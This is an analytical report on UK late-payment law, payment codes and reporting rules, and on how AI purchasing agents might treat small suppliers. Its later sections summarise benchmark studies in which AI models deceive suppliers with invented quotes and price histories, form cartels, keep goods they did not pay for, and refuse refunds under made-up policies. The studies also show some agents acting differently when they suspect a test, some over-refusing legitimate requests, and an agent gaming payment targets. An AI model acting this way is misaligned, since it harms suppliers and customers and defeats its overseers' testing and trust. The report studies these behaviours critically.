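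The trucking evidence, like the QuickPay research, is stronger than the UK closure estimate, and it measures business failures instead of jobs. However, trucking is a favorable case for a cap on payment terms. The law covered the whole industry, so a customer could not get longer terms by switching trucking companies. It could have avoided the cap by buying its own trucks, but for many customers that would have cost far more than the lost credit.

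### What happened when a Chilean retailer had to pay sooner

In *Financial Contracting and Organizational Form*, Breza and Liberman (2017) studied a large Chilean retailer that had to cut its payment terms from about 90 days to 30 for some small suppliers, but not for larger ones. Breza and Liberman compared changes in the retailer's purchases from the two groups within the same product category, so that a general fall in demand for a product would not distort the result.

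The retailer became 11% less likely to buy from an affected supplier. It shifted some purchases to its own subsidiaries and bought less overall. The effect was smaller in long-standing relationships, perhaps because the two sides could make up for the lost credit in other ways.

The retailer cut its purchases even though, by the arithmetic used so far, a discount of between 0.8% and 2.5% would have left both sides better off. Such bargains did not happen often enough to prevent the fall in trade. Some suppliers may have had lower financing costs than assumed, and the retailer may have been shorter of cash or valued trade credit for other reasons, such as being able to withhold payment for faulty goods.

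The study covers one retailer, so the 11% can't be used to forecast the effect on a whole economy. It also can't show whether suppliers that lost orders found other customers. For a firm that sells most of its output to one retailer, losing those orders could easily do more harm than waiting 60 more days to be paid.

### Which result is the better guide to the UK cap?

The two studies are compatible. In France, customers had few ways to keep their trade credit, while the Chilean retailer could buy from large suppliers on the old terms. A cap on payment times for small firms helps those that keep their customers, but it gives buyers a reason to choose other suppliers.

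The Commercial Payments Bill looks more like the Chilean restriction because it could also give buyers a reason to favour large suppliers. A large retailer could still take 90 days to pay a large supplier but would have to pay a small one within 60. If the import exemption goes ahead, an overseas factory might also be able to offer longer terms than a British workshop. China's rules create a similar incentive because they protect only small and medium-sized firms. France's general cap applies to both small and large suppliers, so it gives a buyer less reason to replace a small French supplier with a large one.

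The incentive would be weaker in the UK than in Chile, because a buyer on 90-day terms would lose 30 days of credit under the cap, compared with 60 in Chile. At 5% annual interest, those 30 days are worth about 0.4% of the price, which is probably too little to make a profit-maximizing buyer leave a good supplier. A purchasing agent with a cash target might still switch, because moving £1.2 million of yearly orders from a supplier on 60-day terms to one on 90-day terms would raise its firm's cash balance by about £99,000.

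The Department's estimates of the Bill's costs don't account for lost orders. They cover only the administrative work of understanding and following the new rules. On that basis, the July 2025 version of the reforms would cost £1.18 billion over ten years, but £1.08 billion of this came from banning retentions, the part of the price that construction customers hold back in case of defects. The other measures came to about £95 million:

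| Measure | Estimated net cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| 60-day cap, falling to 45 days | £3.5 million |
| Deadline for disputing invoices | £24.9 million |
| Mandatory statutory interest | £24.9 million |
| Reporting of interest owed and paid | £22.3 million |
| Checks on reported payment data | £15.7 million |
| Fines | £1.9 million |
| Other powers for the Commissioner | £1.4 million |

The Department estimated that a cap that stayed at 60 days would cost only £0.6 million. It also expected mandatory interest to move about £850 million between businesses over the ten years, mostly from large firms to small ones. It did not estimate the value of most of the benefits. Even if the estimate that late payment costs £11 billion a year is several times too high, the measures other than the retention ban would need to prevent only a small part of that harm to justify their £95 million cost.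 A drop in orders for small suppliers is a more serious risk than the administrative cost.

### Who will enforce the new rules?

Fines deter late payment only if buyers expect to be caught. A buyer with £2 billion of UK turnover that spends £1.2 billion a year with suppliers and pays them all 30 days late would gain about £4.9 million a year, at a 5% cost of funds. The maximum fine would be £20 million, so paying late would still be profitable, before any interest claims, if the yearly chance of receiving that fine were below about one in four. Reputational damage would lower that threshold, and a smaller fine would raise it.

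The Commissioner's office is small, and the Department's assessment assumed that it would check the payment data of 1% of large firms a year. A firm that pays everyone late should attract more attention than that rate implies, but one that delays only the suppliers least likely to complain might not. The Bill would also let the Commissioner decline to investigate for lack of resources, a provision that two opposition peers proposed deleting.

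Philip King, a former Small Business Commissioner, thinks the reforms could go badly wrong without proper enforcement (Ingham, 2026, *£11bn late payment crackdown risks 'car crash', ex-tsar warns*). In the Lords debate, Holmes (*Amendment 73*) called the resources of the Commissioner's office "chronically insufficient" for the work the Bill gives it, although ministers had said that staffing talks were under way. King and Holmes both want the reforms to work, so their doubts are more telling than complaints from large buyers would be.

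More staff would not stop customers from retaliating against suppliers that complain. A customer can stop placing orders, and the supplier may never be able to prove why. Lord Fox proposed in June that small firms should be able to sue a customer that ended a contract, worsened its terms or blacklisted them for using the adjudication scheme or helping an investigation. Once a supplier had shown facts that pointed to retaliation, the customer would have to prove that it had another reason. An agent's records could make such cases easier to decide if the customer kept them and a court could read them.

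The Commissioner's power to open an investigation without a complaint is therefore probably the most useful part of the Bill for dependent suppliers. It would work best if she used payment records to choose which firms to investigate, because nobody could then tell which supplier had spoken up.

### What an agent could still do lawfully

The table shows how UK law applies to a large private buyer whose agent deals with a small British supplier. The last column covers cases where no exemption applies.

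| What the agent does | Under the 1998 Act | Under the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees 90-day terms | Lawful unless "grossly unfair" | Void in new contracts |
| Moves a supplier from 30 days to 60 | Lawful if the supplier agrees | Lawful if the supplier agrees |
| Pays at the first monthly run after the due date | Breach of contract, with interest if claimed | Breach of contract, with full statutory interest and possible fines |
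| Withholds payment over a fault it has invented | Breach of contract | Breach of contract, with an extra £40 or 1% if the dispute is late |
| Raises a real but trivial fault in good time | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Charges the supplier for early payment | Lawful if the supplier agrees | Lawful if the supplier agrees |
| Moves orders to suppliers that can give longer terms | Lawful | Lawful |
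| Places no more orders with a supplier that claimed interest | Lawful if the contract allows it | The same, unless Parliament adds protection |

Late payment is a breach of contract, not a crime, and it often costs the buyer nothing. A purchasing agent told only to avoid penalties could therefore break thousands of contracts. An instruction to pay every invoice by its due date would prevent this and is easy for software to follow.

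Such an instruction would do nothing about long payment terms, and the Department warns that terms could drift toward the maximum as buyers give themselves a safety margin against penalties. If an agent moved 1,000 suppliers like the one in the £1.2 million example from 30-day to 60-day terms, the change would cost them £14.8 million a year in total without breaking the 60-day limit.

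## Do voluntary codes and public reporting make large firms pay sooner?

Late-payment laws work only if somebody claims the interest or investigates the buyer, so governments have also tried publicity. Buyers who sign a voluntary prompt-payment code publicly commit to pay within stated times. They are supposed to keep that promise because somebody checks their payments and they would lose suppliers, customers or contracts if they broke it. Mandatory reporting requires large firms to publish how quickly they pay, whether or not they have signed a code, and suppliers and investors can react to the figures.

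Bad publicity has to be expensive to make a buyer that cares only about profit pay on time. The buyer with £2 billion of turnover in the last section gained about £4.9 million a year by paying everyone 30 days late. If it had a 50% chance of being exposed, the publicity would have to cost it almost £10 million a year before paying on time became more profitable.

### The Prompt Payment Code

The UK's Prompt Payment Code ran from 2008 to 2024. Signatories promised to pay 95% of all invoices within 60 days, and the code later added a target of paying 95% of small suppliers' invoices within 30 days. The code relied partly on forms in which firms declared their own compliance. The Department for Business and Trade stopped asking for these forms while it reviewed the code, according to the Small Business Commissioner's *Self-Declaration*.

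Compliance with the code became easier to check once large firms had to publish their payment times. The Chartered Institute of Credit Management, which then ran the code, used the new data to remove or suspend 17 firms in early 2019, according to the Small Business Commissioner's *Quarterly update* (2019). Later that year the institute suspended 20 more, including AstraZeneca, IBM and Unilever. The Small Business Commissioner's *20 more businesses penalised for failing to pay suppliers on time* reports that a firm had to submit an action plan to return, and that the nine firms reinstated at the time had met the target for at least two consecutive months.

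Roofing Today reported that the Institute had suspended 55 firms and reinstated 26 by early 2020. The reinstatements suggest that some firms paid sooner after the Institute named them. But two months of prompt payment is a short test, and some of these firms might have improved anyway after an unusually bad period.

Other firms ignored the pressure. More than a year after their suspension, four Diageo companies were paying only 32% to 42% of invoices within 60 days, and Unilever UK was paying 51%. The Small Business Commissioner, who had taken over the code, removed all five permanently. They had not engaged with her office, according to the Commissioner's *Major companies are permanently removed from the Prompt Payment Code*. Removal was the harshest penalty available. The code's administrator could not impose fines, according to PYMNTS's *Tardy UK Firms Suspended From Prompt Payment Code*.

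### The Fair Payment Code

The government closed the old code in December 2024 and replaced it with the Fair Payment Code, which the Commissioner's office runs. The Small Business Commissioner's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the change to problems with how the old code operated, and promises higher standards and firmer enforcement. Firms now apply for one of three awards, with thresholds set out in the Small Business Commissioner's *The Fair Payment Code*:

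| Award | All invoices | Invoices from businesses with fewer than 50 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 95% within 30 days | No separate threshold |
| Silver | 95% within 60 days | 95% within 30 days |
| Bronze | 95% within 60 days | No separate threshold |

Applicants must provide their standard contract terms, evidence of their payment times and references from two suppliers. Awards last for up to two years, after which the firm must apply again. A large firm that fails to file its mandatory payment reports can't get an award.

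Silver matches the old code's standard, so Bronze is less strict than that code. If small businesses send only 4% of a firm's invoices, the firm could pay all of those invoices after 90 days and still meet the Gold threshold, though it would fail the Silver one. Award holders also agree to general principles, including paying the undisputed part of an invoice on time, but these are harder to check than a percentage.

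By autumn 2026, the Small Business Commissioner listed 845 award holders, including 373 Gold, 153 Silver and 317 Bronze, up from 713 in the summer. Charities, universities and businesses of any size can join, and many of those listed are consultancies. Even if all 845 were large firms, they would equal less than 9% of the roughly 9,600 businesses that had filed mandatory reports by May 2023.

*Fair Payment Code needs to work together with network*, published by Designing Buildings, quotes an industry speaker who argued that the code would have limited value unless major clients required it, and that Bronze amounted to little more than obeying the law. The criticism of Bronze will become more accurate if Parliament passes the 60-day cap.

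### SupplierPay

The Obama administration launched the SupplierPay pledge in July 2014 with 26 companies, including Apple and Coca-Cola. The companies promised to pay small suppliers faster or help them get cheaper finance. A company could therefore keep its pledge by offering supply chain finance, even if it also lengthened its payment terms and left some suppliers worse off.

SupplierPay set no common deadline and didn't require companies to publish their payment times, so outsiders couldn't tell which companies had kept their promise. The program faded after the Obama administration left office in 2017, and it didn't produce the kind of evidence that QuickPay did.

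### What large firms have to report

The UK has required large companies and partnerships to report on their payments since 2017. The Department for Business and Trade's *Reporting on Payment Practices and Performance Regulations* (2024) gives the size test at the time. A firm had to report if it exceeded at least two of three limits: £36 million in turnover, £18 million in total assets and 250 employees. Twice a year, it has to publish:

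- the average number of days it took to pay
- the share of payments made within 30 days, in 31 to 60 days, and later
- the share of payments due that it did not make within the agreed terms
- its standard and longest payment terms, and how it handles disputes
- whether it offers supply chain finance or belongs to a payment code

The count of days to payment starts the day after the firm receives the invoice. A director has to approve each report. Failing to publish on time and knowingly publishing false figures are both criminal offenses punishable by a fine. Earlier reports gave only the number of late payments. The 2024 changes added their value and a separate figure for disputed invoices.

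Australia has had a similar system since 2021 for businesses with more than A$100 million in yearly income, but its reports cover payments to small suppliers specifically. This makes them more useful to a small firm than British reports, in which a company that pays its large suppliers in 20 days and its small ones in 70 can show a respectable average. Since a 2024 change in the law, the Australian government can also order persistently slow payers to disclose their slow payment on their own websites.

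In principle, UK suppliers can check a large customer's payment reports before signing a contract. In a government review, 92% of respondents agreed that the reports had made payment practices more transparent, but only 46% thought they had overcome large firms' information advantage. Small suppliers often have no accounts department and little time to study the figures. A supplier's own AI agent could look them up before every quotation, although that wouldn't help much if the supplier can't afford to turn the customer down.

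Organizations with more influence use the data too. Build UK, a construction trade body, publishes a league table, and the Federation of Small Businesses contacts slow payers directly. The government can exclude slow payers from large contracts. Since October 2025, according to the Law Gazette, firms bidding for government contracts worth more than £5 million have had to show that they pay within an average of 45 days, where the limit used to be 55. A large contractor could easily lose more money by missing out on that work than it gains by paying late.

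### Have payment times fallen?

Large firms' payment times barely changed in the first years of public reporting. They averaged 37.2 days in both 2018 and 2021, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Reporting on Payment Practices and Performance Regulations* (2022). The UK government's *Payment and cash flow review report* (2023) found some improvement after that. By December 2022, the average was 35.6 days, and firms were paying 25.2% of invoices late, compared with 28% three years earlier.

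In a European survey cited by the Department for Business and Trade, however, UK businesses said in 2023 that their business customers took an average of 58 days to pay, up from 51 the year before. The survey covers customers of every size and relies on what suppliers say, so it isn't a direct check on the large firms' reports.

Late payment is still common. SMEWeb's *Almost £9 billion of invoices paid late by large UK companies* quotes a campaigner who says "transparency alone is not enough" without consequences for persistent offenders. The Commercial Payments Bill would add fines. It has reached the House of Commons, according to the Small Business Commissioner's *Late Payments Bill*.

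### Do codes change behavior, or do prompt payers join them?

Firms that already pay promptly have the most to gain from joining a code, so it is hard to tell whether a code makes firms pay sooner. The Fair Payment Code makes this harder, because a firm has to show that it meets the payment threshold before it gets an award. Award holders will therefore pay faster than other firms on average even if the code has no effect. A fair test would follow the same firms before and after they joined and compare them with similar firms that didn't.

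The best available study of the old code, Flynn and Li's *Determinants of supplier payment times before and during the pandemic* (2023), compares signatories with other firms but doesn't follow firms as they join. It uses the mandatory reports of 509 large UK firms from 2018 to 2021. Payment times did not differ significantly between the two groups over the whole period. But signatories cut their average from 34 days before the pandemic to 27 days during it, while the other firms' average stayed about the same.

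Flynn and Li attribute the seven-day fall to public expectations that firms with an ethical commitment would help struggling suppliers. That is plausible, and a long-standing habit of paying promptly can't explain a change. But only about 9% of the sample, or roughly 45 firms, had signed a code. If slow payers among them left during those years, the signatories' average payment time would have fallen without any firm paying sooner.

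The timing also makes it hard to identify the cause. The code's administrator had started naming offenders in 2019, and from that September the government could consider bidders' payment records when awarding large contracts. Flynn and Li cite evidence that some of the biggest government contractors paid faster because they might otherwise be excluded. The code may have worked as much because firms feared losing contracts as because they had promised to follow it.

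Flynn and Li also found that firms using electronic invoicing did not pay sooner on average, even though it should speed up processing. This casts doubt on technology as a fix for late payment. The researchers suggest that some firms had automated a slow approval process. Their data recorded only whether a firm used electronic invoicing, not how well, so firms that used it well may still have paid faster.

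### The evidence on mandatory reporting is stronger

When reporting is mandatory, prompt payers can't skew the results by being more likely to volunteer. Boghossian and Carnes (2025), in *Mandated Public Disclosure and Trade Credit Payment Practices*, compared firms just above the size limits for reporting with firms just below them, before and after the rules began. These firms should be similar in most other ways. Those that had to report started paying sooner, but mainly if they had plenty of cash and little debt.

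Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that large firms' unpaid supplier bills fell by 12.7% after the rules came in. For a buyer that takes 40 days to pay and keeps buying the same amount, that means paying about five days sooner. Small and medium-sized firms' unpaid customer invoices fell by 11.3%. These firms don't file payment reports, and a buyer can't lower the unpaid invoices in its suppliers' accounts by manipulating its own report, so much of the improvement was probably real.

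Disclosure also hurt slow payers, as the theory predicts. *The Check Is in the Mail* found that firms with late payments lost suppliers and that their share prices fell after the disclosure. Buyers subject to the rules reduced their late payments, and the worst offenders improved the most. These buyers also had less cash coming in, borrowed more, invested less and later made lower profits. Part of the suppliers' gain therefore came at the buyers' expense, and a full account of the policy should include the lost investment.

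These findings are consistent with the average payment time staying at 37 days from 2018 to 2021. The reports contain no figures from before 2017, so they would not show any improvement that came as soon as the rules began. The studies also measure change relative to firms that did not have to report, and those firms may have started paying more slowly.

For the supplier in the £1.2 million example, getting paid five days sooner frees about £16,400 and saves around £2,500 a year at a 15% cost of funds, while costing the buyer about £800. If the rules speed up payment by close to five days, they are good value, because the joint gain from this one supplier would cover the roughly £1,300 a year that the Department for Business and Trade estimates a typical firm outside construction spends on reporting.

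But the suppliers that most need the money seem to gain the least. Pérez-Cavazos found larger benefits for small firms with strong competitive positions and easier access to finance. In *The Check Is in the Mail*, late payments fell more where the supplier was especially important to the buyer. Publicity gives buyers a reason to pay some suppliers sooner, and they will probably start with the ones they most need to keep.

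### Better figures without faster payment

The government expected some firms to manipulate the measures. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy warned that they could split large payments or raise unfair disputes. The definitions leave room for other methods too:

| What the firm does | Figure that improves | Does the UK report reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Splits a large payment and pays the small parts quickly | Share paid within 30 days | Yes, if readers compare number with value |
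| Disputes a sound invoice | Share paid on time, if disputes don't count as late | Partly, because disputes now appear separately and still count as late |
| Sends an invoice back for a minor correction | Average days, if the count restarts | No |
| Lengthens its payment terms | Share paid on time | Yes, in the average and the longest terms |
| Leaves its oldest invoices unpaid | Average days | Partly, because they count as late in the period when they fell due |

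A firm that owes £100,000 on one invoice could make nine payments of £1,000 within 30 days and pay the other £91,000 on day 100. It would have made 90% of its payments within 30 days, but the supplier would have received only 9% of the money in that time. The Department for Business and Trade added the value of payments to the reports to expose this kind of trick.

Moving the start date is harder to detect. If a buyer rejects an invoice on day 20 because an order number is missing, receives a corrected one the next day and pays on day 50, it may report a wait of 29 days even though the supplier waited 50. Some rejections are necessary, and the reports don't show how many invoices a firm sends back.

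A firm's reported average payment time covers only the invoices it has paid. A firm that has paid 900 invoices after 30 days and still owes 100 that are 200 days old can report an average of 30 days. If it then pays those 100, its average rises to 47 days, so it looks worse in the period when it clears its oldest invoices.

Supply chain finance also complicates the average payment time. If a buyer has 90-day terms and a bank pays half its invoices on day 10, the average is 50 days when measured to the date suppliers get their money, but 90 days when measured to the date the buyer pays. According to Flynn and Li, firms were supposed to use the later date, which makes suppliers' waits look longer than they are. Using the earlier date would make long terms look harmless and hide what suppliers pay for the finance. The Department for Business and Trade planned to clarify the rule in 2024, but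 no single average can show both how long suppliers wait and what the finance costs them.

Nobody has measured how common these tactics are. Flynn and Li mention critics who distrust the reports because they are unaudited. The fall in small firms' unpaid invoices suggests that manipulation can't explain all of the improvement, but the practice could still be common at particular firms.

### What a purchasing agent would need to know

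A firm's treasurer may know that its Silver award commits it to paying small suppliers within 30 days. That promise appears in a public directory, but it may be missing from the contracts, supplier records and instructions used by the AI agent that negotiates with suppliers. If the agent moved 1,000 small suppliers from 30-day to 60-day terms and paid on the last day, it would break the firm's promise to all of them. The firm might not notice until it applied to renew the award.

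Even if the agent is told about the award, it needs each supplier's headcount and the date each invoice first arrived to apply the Silver threshold, which covers suppliers with fewer than 50 employees. Many purchasing systems don't record headcount. An agent could search the directory for its own firm's award, but that wouldn't settle whether it should treat what it finds there as an instruction.

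A purchasing agent can meet a code's payment target while paying most of the money late. Suppose a firm tells its agent to pay 95% of invoices within 30 days, the Gold threshold, and otherwise hold on to cash. The firm receives 9,500 invoices for £200 each and 500 for £20,000 each. The agent can pay all the £200 invoices on day 30 and the others on day 120. This meets the threshold, but only 16% of the money reaches suppliers within 30 days, and the firm keeps £10 million for three months longer. Many of the £20,000 invoices could come from small builders or workshops, for which one such payment may cover a month's wages.

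The agent can produce misleading figures without being asked to, because paying the smallest bills first is the cheapest way to reach the target. A better target would be the average time small suppliers wait for each pound, from delivery until the money arrives, including on invoices that are disputed or still unpaid. The firm should also keep the agent from changing the recorded delivery dates, or the agent could improve this measure without paying anyone sooner.

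## How have AI agents treated suppliers when told to maximize profit?

A purchasing agent that could profit by mistreating suppliers won't necessarily do it. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents running businesses, has run the longest series of tests of what AI models do in that position. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year.

The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and deals with complaints. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told to maximize its profits and bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year. This is the same kind of target as the quarterly cash balance discussed earlier.

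Some of the simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the deal after agreeing to it, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. In a second version, called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

### Invented prices and invented loyalty

In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The claim got it a 40% price cut. According to the website Claude World, the model had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with this supplier. It also cited competing quotes for chips, but those quotes appeared nowhere in the simulation. Inc. reports that Andon Labs' list of the model's misconduct included taking advantage of another player's desperate situation.

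A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, lied to suppliers about the prices it had been paying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts "for months". It had used that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

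Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Asking for a very low price doesn't count, because that is ordinary negotiation. The same distinction works for payment terms:

| Hard but honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|
| Asks for 90 days and says it will otherwise buy elsewhere, which is true | Claims that a competitor has accepted 90 days when none has |
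| Keeps quiet about the shortest term its firm would accept | Cites a company policy on 90-day terms that doesn't exist |
| Offers larger orders in return for later payment, and places them | Promises larger orders that it doesn't plan to place |
| Withholds part of a payment because goods arrived damaged | Reports a fault that it knows isn't there |

A small supplier has no easy way to check a claim about a competitor's terms, since it can't ask its rivals what they have agreed to.

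### From one model to the next

The results show no steady improvement or decline. The table lists models that Andon Labs tested in 2026 and, where a comparable figure exists, each model's average balance over five or six solo runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, false claims of loyalty |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive negotiation |
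| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Invented a competing quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Invented a quote, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Invented a quote, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |

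This table doesn't distinguish a model that lied once in a year from one that lied every week, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would lie to a supplier.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing agreements with rivals. But less than two weeks later, in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the new model had falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. The model also planned to make a rival depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

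Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, tested in September, considered fixing prices with rivals about thirty times and rejected the idea every time, but it still lied to suppliers. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses to break competition law will also be honest about the quotes it has received. It can't rely on the maker's record either, because OpenAI's earlier GPT models had scored well without misconduct, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

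新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November on the latest Claude result, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 spent much of the year suspecting that it was in a test. It even recalled details from a paper about the benchmark. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked 12th.

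This suspicion makes the results harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, so a model may behave worse when it thinks nobody real will lose money. It may also behave better because it thinks somebody is watching. A purchasing agent handling real invoices could therefore behave better or worse than it did in testing, and good behavior in a test that the model recognized is weak evidence of honesty.

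### Does lying pay?

The agents got some discounts with these falsehoods. Opus 5.5 invented a soda price 26% below what it had been paying, and the new supplier accepted it. But that supplier might have offered a good price anyway to win a customer, and a wholesaler that wouldn't go below $1.20 would have refused it.

Across whole runs, lying was only weakly linked to profit. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made the most money. It cost about $810 in fees to run for a simulated year, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra was still about $380 ahead, but that lead means little because scores vary by more than $1,000 between runs. A firm that chose Astra for its honesty would not have lost any measurable profit.

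Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving suppliers and its profits fell, but honesty doesn't fully explain the fall. Opus 4.7 did negotiate prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. However, Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty, overpriced its drinks and wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much better with less reasoning, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and made it lose track of earlier events.

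Andon Labs says the best performers work consistently through the year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Neither approach requires lying. The simulation may also understate how much lying hurts a buyer, because it ends after a year and real wholesalers talk to each other.

### Refunds, extra goods and broken promises

Some of the misconduct was keeping money or goods that belonged to someone else, which resembles late payment more than a false quote does. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An honest buyer would tell the supplier about such mistakes. A small supplier that doesn't notice one loses the full value of the goods.

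Customers who asked for refunds also did badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund but then decided not to send it. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds as one of its successes and said this had saved hundreds of dollars.

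A person waiting for a refund is in much the same position as a small supplier with an overdue invoice. Each is owed a modest sum and has little leverage over the firm that owes it. But the firm may dispute whether a refund is due at all, while an approved invoice has a fixed amount and a due date, so a model that ignores refund claims might still pay approved invoices.

Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rival agents, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Many of those truces were agreements not to compete on price, which customers are better off without. Opus 5.5's conduct is more worrying for suppliers, because it misled them about terms they had already agreed. An agent that misled suppliers about payment dates could insist that a contract allowed 60 days when it allowed 30, and a supplier with poor records might give in.

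### When thinking costs money

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to run 20 commercially available models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, through a similar year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their working paper. The agents started with $500 and a few chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers and negotiate wholesale prices themselves. An agent worked alone in some experiments, while in others four agents shared a market and could email each other.

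Soltes and Jung neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade them to. The agents' misconduct included refusing refunds by describing defects as normal product variation or by citing company policies that didn't exist. Three agents also formed a cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, and argued when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate because the agents' reasoning connects it to profit. That rules out simple confusion as the explanation for many of the refused refunds. Soltes suggests that the most straightforward way to assign responsibility may be to hold the supervising manager accountable, but points out that much of the efficiency is lost if a person has to check every decision.

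The agents also paid a fee for the text they generated, so reasoning cost them money. In their reasoning logs, they weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Some concluded that even considering a refund was a burden and ignored the requests altogether.

A similar charge could hurt small suppliers even if the buyer didn't want to keep their money. Suppose a supplier asks why its £200 invoice is still unpaid. Keeping that money for another month is worth about 80p to a buyer with a 5% cost of funds. Reading the message, finding the delivery receipt and fixing the error could cost more than that. The work is about the same for a £20,000 invoice but easier to justify, so an agent that economizes on thinking will neglect the smallest claims first.

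A firm can avoid this fairly cheaply. If its system automatically pays every approved invoice on the due date, the agent only has to handle the exceptions. The firm could also exclude the cost of answering suppliers from the agent's target.

### Do different instructions help?

Some models seem to behave better when they expect a penalty. Opus 4.8 declined one offer to fix prices because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought its refusals were better explained by fear of consequences than by ethics. Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails would save money and carry no clear penalty. By contrast, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion, reasoning that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

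It was right about the penalty. Agents in that test could report problems to management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nothing followed. But these remarks come from the models' reasoning, not from a comparison of runs with and without a penalty, so they can't show how large a penalty would have to be to change their behavior.

The evidence on instructions is more direct, though it comes from other settings. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI models manage other AI agents. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested.

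*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who give the instructions. Participants could earn more by misreporting a die roll, and they either reported it themselves or delegated the report to a machine. Most stayed honest when they had to specify what the machine should report. Participants cheated far more when they could set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and leave the rest to the machine.

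A treasurer who tells an agent to improve the cash position is in the second situation. The agent could pay small builders late without the treasurer asking for it, and the treasurer may not even have thought of it.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but language models were far more likely than people to carry out a fully dishonest request. Prohibitions that named the specific misconduct reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The compliance rates may not apply to purchasing agents, because the models were older than those in the 2026 vending tests and the task involved rolling dice, not buying supplies. Specific prohibitions probably still work better than general ones, since "Never cite a quote you haven't received" gives an agent much less leeway than "be ethical".

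### When the agent gives in too easily

An agent can also fail its own firm by being too helpful to the supplier. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that each acted for one party while talking to another with different interests. The other party probed for secrets, flattered the agent or invented urgency. In one illustration, an agent selling a used car reveals the lowest price the seller would take, then accepts even less when the buyer threatens to leave.

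Li and Shi scored an agent as harmful if it leaked a secret, gave in to pressure, or refused reasonable requests. They counted refusals because an agent that refuses everything never leaks anything. Of the 13 models, nine failed in less than 20% of cases, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one was in between. The three worst models failed almost always because they refused their own principal's legitimate requests.

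A fixed set of seven loyalty rules kept the nine better models at or below 20%, but every change Li and Shi tried that reduced leaks increased excessive refusals, and vice versa. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills for consumers, and so has a commercial interest in the problem. However, the trade-off is more credible because reporting it doesn't help sell such agents.

Suppose a buyer tells its agent to ask for 60 days but accept 30 if it must. The supplier asks for the shortest term the agent would accept, and the agent reveals it. In the £1.2 million example, the disclosure costs the buyer £4,900 a year and saves the supplier £14,800, so the two firms are better off overall. But this is a poor way to protect small suppliers, because an agent that yields to pressure helps whoever presses hardest. That is more likely to be a large supplier with trained sales staff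 than a workshop owner answering emails at night.

Under Li and Shi's definition of loyalty, an agent has to keep its principal's secrets and hold its position. Neither requires it to lie, for instance by inventing a competitor. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a model can bargain well enough to make a good profit without lying.

### Paying suppliers late

None of these experiments tests whether an agent will delay payment to small suppliers. In Vending-Bench, agents bargain mainly over the price of stock, and the score doesn't record how long a supplier waits to be paid. The competitive chatbot in Herold and colleagues' experiments won longer payment terms, but people played the suppliers and the chatbot had no invoices to pay.

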